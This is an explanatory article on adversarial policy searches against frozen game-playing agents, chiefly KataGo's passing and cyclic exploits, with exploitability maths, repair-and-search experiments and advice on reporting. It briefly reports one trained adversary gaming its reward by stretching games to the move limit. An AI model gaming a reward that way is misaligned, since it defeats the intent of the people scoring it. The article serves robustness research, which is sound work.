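# How completely can adversarial search find the exploits of a trained game-playing agent?

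## What an exploit search looks for and what full coverage would mean

An exploit search is a method for finding weaknesses in a game-playing agent. A researcher takes a trained agent, the *victim*, prevents it from learning further, and trains a second agent, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. Researchers have run such searches in Go, poker and contests between simulated robots. In Go, adversaries that lose to human amateurs have beaten programs far stronger than any human.

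A search usually returns one way of beating the victim, which may have other weaknesses. Anyone who wants to repair the victim or rely on it needs some idea of how much the search missed. *Coverage* is roughly the share of a victim's weaknesses that a search procedure finds. An exact definition requires a little game theory.

### A fixed victim and a learning opponent

The games here have two players and are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In chess or Go, a win usually scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in every situation a player can face.

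Most strong game programs learn their policies by *self-play*, in which an agent improves by playing against itself or its past versions. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, an agent that reached this equilibrium would have no exploitable weakness. Real training runs have no such guarantee. They also expose the agent to a particular range of play, and *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that other opponents can take it outside that range with valid moves.

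During self-play both sides keep changing. In an exploit search only the adversary does, and the problem becomes simpler in form. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, wrote this down for simulated robot games. In state $s$ the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$, and a transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. Because the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, the researcher can fold it into the rules of the environment:

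$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The victim's reply is now part of the adversary's environment, much like a roll of dice. This leaves a single-agent learning problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) applies. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversary at the end of each game for a win and penalised it for a loss or a tie.

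The *threat model* sets out what the attacker may do. The attacker has to win by legal play and can affect what the victim observes only through its own moves. Gleave and colleagues compare this to driving, where a pedestrian can step into the road but cannot add noise to the pixels of a car's camera. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) sets aside, on the same grounds, an attack that another group developed at about the same time. That attack added two chosen moves to a Go board, and an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could just make it resign.

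Studies differ somewhat in how much access the attacker has to the victim. The robot experiments allowed unlimited samples of the victim's actions but no view of its weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues allowed "gray-box" access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the output but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. Hiding the weights also rules out a meaningless kind of success, because an attacker who could copy the victim would win half the games without any training.

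Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Studying a program that kept learning from its losses would require a different threat model.

### Best response and exploitability

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest on average against one given opponent. Let $u(\alpha, \nu)$ be the adversary's average score when it plays policy $\alpha$ against the victim's policy $\nu$. Let $v^*$ be the game value, the average score for the adversary's side when both sides play perfectly. The victim's *exploitability* is

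$$e(\nu) = \max_{\alpha} u(\alpha, \nu) - v^*$$

The first term is the score of a best response. A perfect victim holds every opponent to $v^*$ or less, so its exploitability is zero. Any other victim has an exploitability above zero.

As an example of the calculation, suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

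| Adversary's choice | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which scores an average of 0.25 a round. Mixing the choices cannot do better, because the score of a mixture is a weighted average of the rows. Perfect play in this game means choosing each option a third of the time, which gives a game value of zero, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. A perfect player would never reveal the flaw, because the three rows average to zero.

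Published figures often cover a pair of policies $\pi$, one for each seat at the table. Timbers and colleagues add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response and divide by the number of players $n$:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of player $i$'s opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula and finds the best responses exactly by linear programming, which is possible in small games. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game, is large, with roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, but its best responses can still be calculated exactly. Go has around $10^{170}$ decision points, and an exact calculation may have to cover the whole tree of possible games.

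In Go, researchers therefore train an adversary and use its score in place of the maximum. The adversary's true average score cannot exceed the maximum, because the maximum is taken over all policies, including the adversary's. Suppose a search against the rock-heavy victim produces an adversary that plays paper 60% of the time and the other two options 20% each. It earns 0.10 a round, so the researcher can conclude that the exploitability is at least 0.10, give or take the sampling error of a finite match. The true figure is 0.25. If the search had instead produced an adversary that always plays rock, it would score zero, but that would not be evidence that the victim is sound.

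The gap can be wide in practice too. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned adversary in limit hold'em against a player that picks its actions at random, for which the exact best-response value is known. Best responses to this player win 8.8 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, summed over both seats. The learned adversary won 7.96, and local best response, an older method built for poker, won 5.69. Since the victim was the same each time, the differences come entirely from the search method.

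Exploitability differs from playing strength. Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, in Go. The weaker version won only 23.25% of its games against the stronger one, yet an adversary trained against the weaker version won roughly 20% of games, compared with 40% for one trained against the stronger version. Both adversaries' win rates are lower bounds, so a better search could reverse the order.

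Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a very small poker game, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a player from the early stages of an equilibrium-finding algorithm has 1.01. Yet the learned adversary had more difficulty exploiting the second. A strong chess agent with a single flaw that an opponent can always bring about and that always loses the game would have the same exploitability as an agent that resigns on its first move, because a best response beats either one every time. But the strong agent's flaw could take far longer to find.

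### KataGo and visits

Much of the evidence on exploit searches comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Go players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory and capture enemy stones. KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy head) and an estimate of who will win (the value head). A tree search then tries out continuations. It starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree of moves it has examined so far, at each step taking the move $m$ with the highest value of

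$$V(m) + 1.1\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N(m)}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the search has already tried move $m$, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of these counts over all available moves. $P(m)$ is the probability the network initially gave the move, and $V(m)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined after it. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Each walk adds one position to the tree, and at the end KataGo picks a move, strongly favouring the one it explored most. The search can correct the network's errors, but the network also steers the search, so the search may need many walks to find a good reply to which the network gives almost no probability.

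The number of *visits* is how many positions are examined before each move, and it is the main control on how strongly a given network plays. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional with no search and at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimated its Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, to be more than 600 points above the top human's. These estimates assume that strength carries over consistently from one opponent to the next. The victim in an exploit search is a particular network at a particular visit count, and a win rate means little unless both are given. KataGo's first official release to support transformer networks, a newer and stronger design, came out in July 2026, and the first such networks joined its training run in August. New games are needed to tell whether a result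 against a 2022 network also holds against these.

### Telling an exploit from stronger play

An adversary that beats the victim may just be the better player. Someone could train a copy of KataGo for longer, or let it search more deeply, and call the result an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much computation their adversaries used. They also check whether the adversary beats the victim but loses to a baseline player, in their case a human amateur, whom the victim beats. General strength alone can't explain this pattern, so the adversary must be winning through something specific to the victim.

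The rock-paper-scissors example has the same circle. A player who always chooses paper earns 0.25 a round against the rock-heavy victim. The victim earns 0.25 a round against a player who always chooses scissors, and that player beats the paper player every round.

Circles are expected in rock-paper-scissors, but they were a surprise in Go because earlier work had argued that players of games like Go fall into a more consistent order as their skill rises. Gleave and colleagues found a similar break in this order in a contest where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. Their adversary won 86% of games against the runner without ever standing up. When they hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99%. Hiding an ordinary blocker's position instead hurt the runner, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

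This test can confirm an exploit but can't rule one out. An adversary might know an exploit and also play well in general, in which case it would beat the baseline too and no circle would appear. Someone would then have to study the games to judge whether the victim lost through a mistake it should not make. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) offers a standard for such mistakes. The victim has made one if an all-knowing observer could choose a moment for a human of ordinary skill to take over, and the human, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better outcome.

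### Families, variants and coverage

An *exploit* is a repeatable way of making the victim lose through a mistake it should not make. An *exploit family* is a set of exploits that rely on the same underlying mistake, and its members are *variants*. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found in Go were variants in one family, because they captured a ring-shaped group of the victim's stones and differed mainly in the ring's size, place and contents. Separating families is harder in practice, and a later section discusses how to do it.

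Coverage counts families:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{families the search procedure finds}}{\text{families the victim has}}$$

Suppose a victim agent has five families of exploits. Ten searches each find a winning adversary, but nine of the adversaries use variants from one family and the tenth uses an exploit from another. Coverage is 40%, because the searches found two of the five families.

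Nobody knows the total number of exploit families for a program like KataGo, and that total depends on what counts as an exploit. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so every program makes mistakes somewhere, and a count of families needs a threshold, such as a minimum win rate against the victim at a stated number of visits. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover. Those that remain are likely to be hard to find, so a short search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there.

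### Three claims about a finished search

People who report on a search may claim that it found an exploit, the worst exploit, or every family of exploits. These claims need very different evidence.

One adversary that wins repeatedly is enough to show that a search found an exploit, provided a check rules out stronger play as the reason for the wins. Later failures to find other exploits do not weaken this result.

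The worst exploit is the one that a best response would use, and a lower bound usually cannot establish that no exploit scores higher than the one already found. The exception is when only wins and losses count and an adversary wins every game, because no higher score is possible. "Worst" can also mean easiest to find, and Tseng and colleagues define a measure of this kind as the least computation that would train an adversary to a given win rate. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack shows only that this minimum is no higher than the computation the attacker used.

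A claim to have found every family of exploits is stronger still. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their method "lacks formal guarantees", and even a guaranteed best response would not support this claim unless the exploitability were zero. For example, the rock-paper-scissors victim might instead play rock a third of the time, paper half the time and scissors a sixth. Always playing paper then earns 1/3 − 1/6, or 1/6 a round, because the victim chooses rock more often than scissors. Always playing scissors earns 1/2 − 1/3, also 1/6, because the victim chooses paper more often than rock. A search that returns "always paper" has found a worst exploit and measured the exploitability exactly, but it has missed that the victim also plays paper too often. If the developer then repairs the known flaw by shifting some of the victim's play from rock to scissors until each has a quarter, always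 playing paper earns nothing. But always playing scissors now earns 1/4, so the victim is more exploitable than before.

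## Running a search from a random start

The standard exploit search starts the adversary's network from random weights, so it plays almost randomly at first. The researcher chooses a reward, a learning algorithm and a budget, has the adversary play the fixed victim many times, and then tests the trained adversary in a separate match. Gleave and colleagues established this method with simulated robots. Extending it to Go required adding a tree search that predicts the victim's replies and a series of weaker victims to practise on.

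### The first attack, on simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that another group had released after training them by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. In "You Shall Not Pass", where one humanoid tries to run past another, the adversary played the blocker. Each humanoid's network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

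The adversary learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects a batch of play with the current policy and then adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. To keep each adjustment small, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

Here $r$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result. The clip function limits $r$ to between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one round does not increase PPO's objective any further. Each run had 20 million steps, or about 1,200 batches of 16,384 steps. A run took around eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many steps as the victim's training.

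The victims' training began with extra rewards during play, but the adversary received a reward only at the end of the game, so it could win in any way the rules allowed. It won 86% of games without ever standing up, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. A bonus for staying upright would have steered the adversary away from this exploit.

A reward for beating the victim works because the game is zero-sum. In other games, an adversary can lower the victim's score by sabotaging the game for both players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a coin-collecting game in which every victim scored zero against the standard attack because the adversary collected no coins, so the scores revealed nothing about the victims.

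Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events in training). Their training curves show the median and full range of the five. The 86% figure comes from the best of the five, measured over 1,000 games.

Reporting only the best run is reasonable when the aim is to show that an exploit exists, but it hides how often a single run succeeds. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, training five adversaries raises the chance of finding it to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

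Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) report a much weaker result from the same method in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, where it won 56% of games in "You Shall Not Pass". They also played 1,000 games, so chance in the match can account for only a few points of the 30-point gap. Different seeds, or a different way of choosing the final adversary, might explain much of it. But their ordinary blocker, which needed no new training, won 38% of games rather than 47%, so the test conditions probably differed as well.

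### The masked victim

The adversary on the ground won mainly through what the runner observed, and physical obstruction, such as tripping the runner, played little part. Gleave and colleagues tested this by masking the runner, which meant replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's observations with fixed values from a typical starting pose. The blocker's body could still get in the way. The masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary, though it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker.

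Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the runner, using a blocker that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Each won less than 1% of games, so the adversary must have learned to do something more specific than act strangely. In a penalty shootout between two robots, the same kinds of untrained opponent won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so an adversary's win rate in that game means little unless it is compared with theirs.

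### Victim-play in Go

Wang and colleagues based their Go attack on KataGo's own training method. In self-play, KataGo runs a tree search before each move. The policy head then learns to imitate the search result, and the value head learns to predict who wins. Because the search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, imitating it makes the network stronger, which makes the next search stronger.

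Wang and colleagues kept this loop but replaced one of the players with the fixed victim, a procedure they call *victim-play*. They trained the adversary only on positions where it is to move, because training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to copy the victim.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the victim's. Evaluating it once took about 2% as much computation as evaluating the victim's network.

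### A search that predicts the victim

KataGo's ordinary search uses one network for both sides and assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. This suits self-play but hides exploits, because a trap looks worthless if the opponent always avoids it. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*, which queries the victim's network at the victim's turns and follows a reply drawn from its output.

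Let $V(r)$ be the value to the adversary of the position after the victim's reply $r$, and let $\pi_\nu(r)$ be the probability that the victim's network gives to that reply. With enough visits, the two searches value a position where the victim is to move at roughly

$$\text{ordinary: } \min_r V(r) \qquad\qquad \text{modified: } \sum_r \pi_\nu(r)\,V(r)$$

Suppose a trap wins the game (+1) if the victim makes a particular reply and loses it (−1) otherwise, and the victim's network gives that reply a probability of 90%. The ordinary search values the trap at −1 and drops it, while the modified search values it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and plays it.

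At the adversary's turns, the search uses the selection rule from the previous section, except that its counts and averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. This matches the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of predicting the victim's reply:

| Variant | Prediction at each victim turn in the tree | Network evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A draw from the victim's policy head | 1 |
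| Symmetry-averaged sampling | The same, after averaging the policy head's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Up to 8 |
| Recursive | A new search with the victim's own settings | As many as the victim has visits |

Apart from the averaging, the sampling variant is accurate for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates a victim that searches. The recursive variant corrects this but can need much more compute. An adversary that uses 600 visits and simulates 100 victim visits at each victim turn needs about 60,000 extra visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much a better prediction would help.

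They also proposed training a separate network to predict the victim's moves, which would take no more computation per move than sampling. Bui and colleagues had done something similar with robots, giving the adversary the prediction as an extra input. Their best version won 89% of penalty shootouts and 67% of games in "You Shall Not Pass". An earlier method with a similar reward but no predictor had won 80% and 68% in the same tests, so prediction seems to have helped only in the shootouts.

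### The random start and the curriculum

Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights because, under their threat model, the attacker cannot read the victim's weights and so cannot copy them. They also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to explore for weaknesses, whereas a copy of the victim might just become a stronger Go player.

The first reason is a rule of the experiment, since anyone can download KataGo's weights, and it doesn't affect which start finds more exploits. The second is a hypothesis about training, related to an earlier argument by Gleave and colleagues. Self-play can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of policy but a large change would win. An adversary with random weights probably starts far from that equilibrium and so has a better chance of finding the large change.

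A random network loses almost every game to a strong victim, and if every game is a loss, the results don't show which moves were better. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in attacks on cooperating teams, where mostly negative early rewards make it hard for training to converge. KataGo's design helps a little because its network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, so it learns something about Go even from lost games.

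The main remedy is a *curriculum*, a sequence of progressively stronger versions of the victim. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from its whole training history, so the sequence is easy to assemble. In their first search, Wang and colleagues used six checkpoints, all without tree search. They began with checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and ended with checkpoint 505, the strongest reliably rated network in mid-2022. The adversary advanced to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games.

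A curriculum can also raise the victim's visits. A later search, against a repaired KataGo, had 28 stages and ended with the victim at 131,072 visits. The computation needed for each training game rises in proportion to the victim's visits, so the last stages used most of the computation. Training that adversary took 14% of the computation used to train the victim, but less than 2% as many games.

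### The passing exploit

The six-stage search found a way to make KataGo end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning certain to be captured if play went on, and remove them before counting. KataGo trains under computer rules that don't include this agreement. Under these rules, an empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither player, unless one player holds it so securely that the program removes the other's stones automatically.

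The adversary took a small corner and scattered weak stones through the much larger area that the victim controlled. The victim could have captured these stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, while the victim scored almost nothing for the area that still contained the weak stones.

With 600 visits, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the final network without search, but the adversary loses to amateurs. In a sample of 250 games, the victim lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

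These figures show that passing and losing were correlated. To test whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues barred the victim from passing until it could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

Some critics objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality, by passing where a sensible human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every feature that makes KataGo follow human conventions, and that its network receives the scoring rules as an input. The objection still has a little merit, because KataGo trained under varying rules. Its developer estimated that this rule set made up a few percent of the training games, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting sets that differ only in details that don't matter here, although no other set was more common. Even so, a person who knew the rules would avoid the loss by capturing the stray stones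 before passing.

The search took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the victim took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the search used at most 0.13% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681 GPU-days for the same network, which would lower the figure to 0.09%.

The search may have needed little compute partly because the first stage of the curriculum, checkpoint 127, was very easy to beat. Without search, checkpoint 127 lost every game to a script that played random legal moves and passed whenever that would win. The script stopped winning when early passing was banned. Random play could therefore find the passing exploit at the first stage, and the adversary mainly had to make it work against later checkpoints. The adversary became specialised as it trained,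 and by the end its win rate against checkpoint 127 had fallen to about 22%.

The exploit weakens quickly once the victim searches. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary at 200 visits. Against a victim with 8 visits, it won only 15% of games with the sampling variant but 88% with the recursive variant, so most of the apparent protection at 8 visits came from the adversary's poor predictions. Even the recursive variant won only 8% against a victim with 16 visits, and the adversary could not exploit the victim at all from 32 visits. The exploit therefore fails well before KataGo reaches superhuman strength. However, the adversary had trained only against victims without search, so these results do not rule out a passing exploit that works against a searching victim after further training.

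### What a report of a search should record

A report of the search should give the number of seeds, the result of every run and the rule for choosing the final adversary. The final match should use new games, because an adversary chosen for its high score in one set of games will tend to do slightly worse in the next. The report should also give both players' visits and the adversary's search variant. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the result for the sampling variant, their passing adversary would have looked nearly harmless at 8 victim visits.

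The compute budget should include the whole search. Gleave and colleagues compared the compute for a single run with that for the victim's training, but they had also tried 100 random combinations of training settings. If each trial had run to full length, the trials would have used 2 billion steps, more than any victim's training. When an adversary starts from an earlier one, the budget should also include the compute used to train the earlier one. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary for 293 GPU-days but list its total as 3,671, because they count the training it inherited. They also point out that anyone who repeats the victim's training with the same compute can expect to win about half the games, so a 50% win rate is impressive only if it took much less compute.

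For the curriculum, the record should list each version of the victim, its visits, the win rate needed to advance and any manual changes. Tseng and colleagues usually required a 75% win rate, but 90% once the victim had about 512 visits and games took a lot of compute. In one run the victim's visits doubled from 128 to 256 too soon and learning stalled, so they went back a stage. They also banned early passing in training games with fewer than 100 victim visits, to stop new adversaries from relearning the passing exploit. A reader who did not know about the ban might think the exploit was absent because the victim was no longer vulnerable to it.

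Changes to the reward belong in the record as well. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learned to prolong games to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers began counting such games as losses, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty harsher than for an ordinary loss.

The stopping rule matters most when a search fails. Gleave and colleagues settled on 20 million steps after seeing little gain from longer runs. Wang and colleagues ended one run because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. Tseng and colleagues had no consistent rule for their repeated attacks, and they warn that progress is hard to forecast. An earlier Go adversary had improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against victims with many visits.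 If the researchers had stopped during that period, they would have reported that the victim was robust.

Nobody can estimate how often the procedure works if reports leave out failed runs. Wang and colleagues disclosed two crashes that delayed training and increased the compute used by one run. Tseng and colleagues reported an adversary that started from the victim's own weights and made no progress in 50 million training steps. They could not rule out that it would have improved eventually, although their other adversaries had all made clear progress by that point.

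## Closing the exploit found and searching again

The most common way to look for a second exploit is to repair the victim so that the first one stops working and run the search again. The researcher then studies the new adversary's games to see how it wins.

The new adversary may have found a different family of exploits, a variant that the repair missed, or a weakness that the repair created. If the second search finds nothing, the victim may have no exploits left, or the search may have missed them.

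### The robot runner

Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game "You Shall Not Pass", where their adversary had beaten the runner by lying on the ground. To close the exploit, they trained one copy of the runner further against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. The adversary's win rate against both copies fell from 87% to about 10%.

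The version that played only against the adversary lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. The other version did better, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. A repair that damages general play makes the second search harder to interpret, because the new adversary may exploit the damage.

Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each repaired runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. Like the first adversary, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. Both also beat the original runner, so the repair had not created the weakness they used.

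That last result is ambiguous. The original runner was easily confused by an opponent on the ground, so the new adversaries may have beaten it by confusing it rather than tripping it. Masking the original runner, as in the earlier experiment, would separate the two explanations, because a masked runner can still be tripped.

### A rule against early passing

Wang and colleagues repaired KataGo with a rule written into the program. After each search, the rule removes passing from KataGo's options unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own *pass-alive territory*. A group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner always passed, and pass-alive territory is roughly the area that such groups enclose. The rule also stops KataGo from playing inside this territory, because it might otherwise fill in its own space and lose the territory.

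The ban that stopped the passing adversary also made KataGo slightly weaker. The repaired network won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The repair also stopped some cruder attacks. A script that played random moves near the edge of the board had won 45% of its games as White against the original network without search, but it had almost no success against the repaired one.

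Wang and colleagues then ran the search again from random weights, this time with the 28-stage curriculum. It found the *cyclic exploit*, in which the adversary captures a ring of the victim's stones.

### The cyclic exploit on the board

In Go, a *liberty* is an empty point next to a group of connected stones. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A surrounded group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two opposing groups are trapped and neither has two eyes, the players usually race to fill each other's liberties.

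The adversary first places a small group in an area where the victim is strong. The victim surrounds this group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it. The victim could usually prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring, because that group has few liberties.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which the victim played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 the victim estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges and left the centre to the victim.

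From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the victim's ring of stones in the top left, using its own "dead" stones to help. Until move 189, the victim could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the move. The victim played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

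In most games that the adversary wins, the victim's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture.

The ring shape itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games.

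The adversary played with 600 visits in all of the following matches:

| Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is fairly uncertain, because 36 wins in 50 games are consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical fix. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

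The adversary was not a strong player in general. It lost to a novice on the team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### What the first search had missed

The 97.3% win rate against the original network is the most important result for coverage. That network had no rule against passing, so the rule cannot explain the adversary's wins. The network must already have had the cyclic weakness when the first search found the passing exploit. If the passing and cyclic exploits count as two families, the first search found at most 50% of the network's exploit families.

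Other programs had the weakness too. Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but a beginner-level player would normally win no games, and the adversary was still predicting its opponent's replies with KataGo's network.

It is less clear that the repair led the second search to a new exploit, because other things also changed. The second search used 2,223 GPU-days, about 109 times the first search's 20.4. Its curriculum began with checkpoint 39, a much smaller and weaker network than checkpoint 127, where the first search began. The curriculum later moved on to victims that used search, which the first adversary never faced in training.

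Tseng and colleagues report that the second search took 164 GPU-days to produce a saved version of the adversary that could beat the final KataGo network playing without search. That is eight times the compute used in the whole first search, although part of it went on the earlier, weaker checkpoints. If Wang and colleagues had stopped the second search at 20 GPU-days, they would probably have had no working attack on the final network and might have concluded that the repair had succeeded.

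That early version did not rely on rings either. The team's expert looked at games from about this point in training, after roughly 220 million steps. The adversary lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties, then left many of its stones around that group open to immediate capture. The victim often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect its stones, and then lost them all. The captured group was sometimes a ring but more often not.

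This earlier exploit almost never worked against a victim with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps the adversary had mostly switched to rings, and it kept improving, from a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days to 94% after 1,206. A researcher who examined only the final adversary would have missed the earlier exploit, so it's worth saving intermediate versions and looking at how they win.

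More computation alone would probably not have led the first search to the cyclic exploit. The passing adversary already won almost every game, so it had very little reward to gain by changing its strategy. A direct test would be to run the long curriculum against the original network, without the passing rule, for the full 2,223 GPU-days. If that search still returned the passing exploit, the repair would probably explain why the second search found the cyclic one.

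### Testing the new exploit on the original victim

Wang and colleagues also found an exploit that their repair had created. It depends on *seki*, a standoff in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave the area alone, which can mean passing at the end of a game.

The repaired KataGo usually can't pass. In one position with a seki in the corner, the original network at 128 visits passed and won by 8.5 points. The repaired network, also at 128 visits, had to move, played into the seki and lost its stones. The opponent could then win by 25.5 points.

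The team discovered this by training another adversary, which started from an early KataGo checkpoint, against the repaired network. The adversary repeatedly set up similar standoffs and beat the repaired network, but it lost to the original. If the team had tested it only against the repaired network, they might have concluded that the first search had missed the seki exploit.

Every test that repairs the victim and searches again therefore needs a match between the new adversary and the unrepaired victim. If the adversary wins consistently by the same means, the weakness was there before the repair. If it loses, the repair may have created the weakness, or the adversary may have become too specialised to exploit the same weakness in a slightly different network.

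An adversary can specialise heavily against one network, even when its type of attack stays the same. Wang and colleagues later trained their cyclic adversary further against a newer KataGo network. It still captured rings, but its win rate against the original network at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 56%. A low win rate against the original victim is therefore weak evidence that the repair caused the new weakness. In the seki case, the games showed that the repair was to blame, because the victim lost by making a move that only the rule forced it to make.

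### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

The passing rule blocked a whole family of exploits at once, so the next adversary had to find a different kind. Nobody has written a comparable rule for rings. KataGo's developers have instead tried to remove that weakness through training, but researchers have repeatedly found new variants of the exploit.

In mid-December 2022, the developers set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from cyclic positions. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wu chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the developers also used cyclic positions found by online players.

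The change worked well against the original adversary. Before it, the adversary had won all 50 games against KataGo's newest network at the time, which played with 200 visits. By May 2023, the adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the current network playing without search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, mostly to see whether it could recover. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the published sample game the ring was now in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

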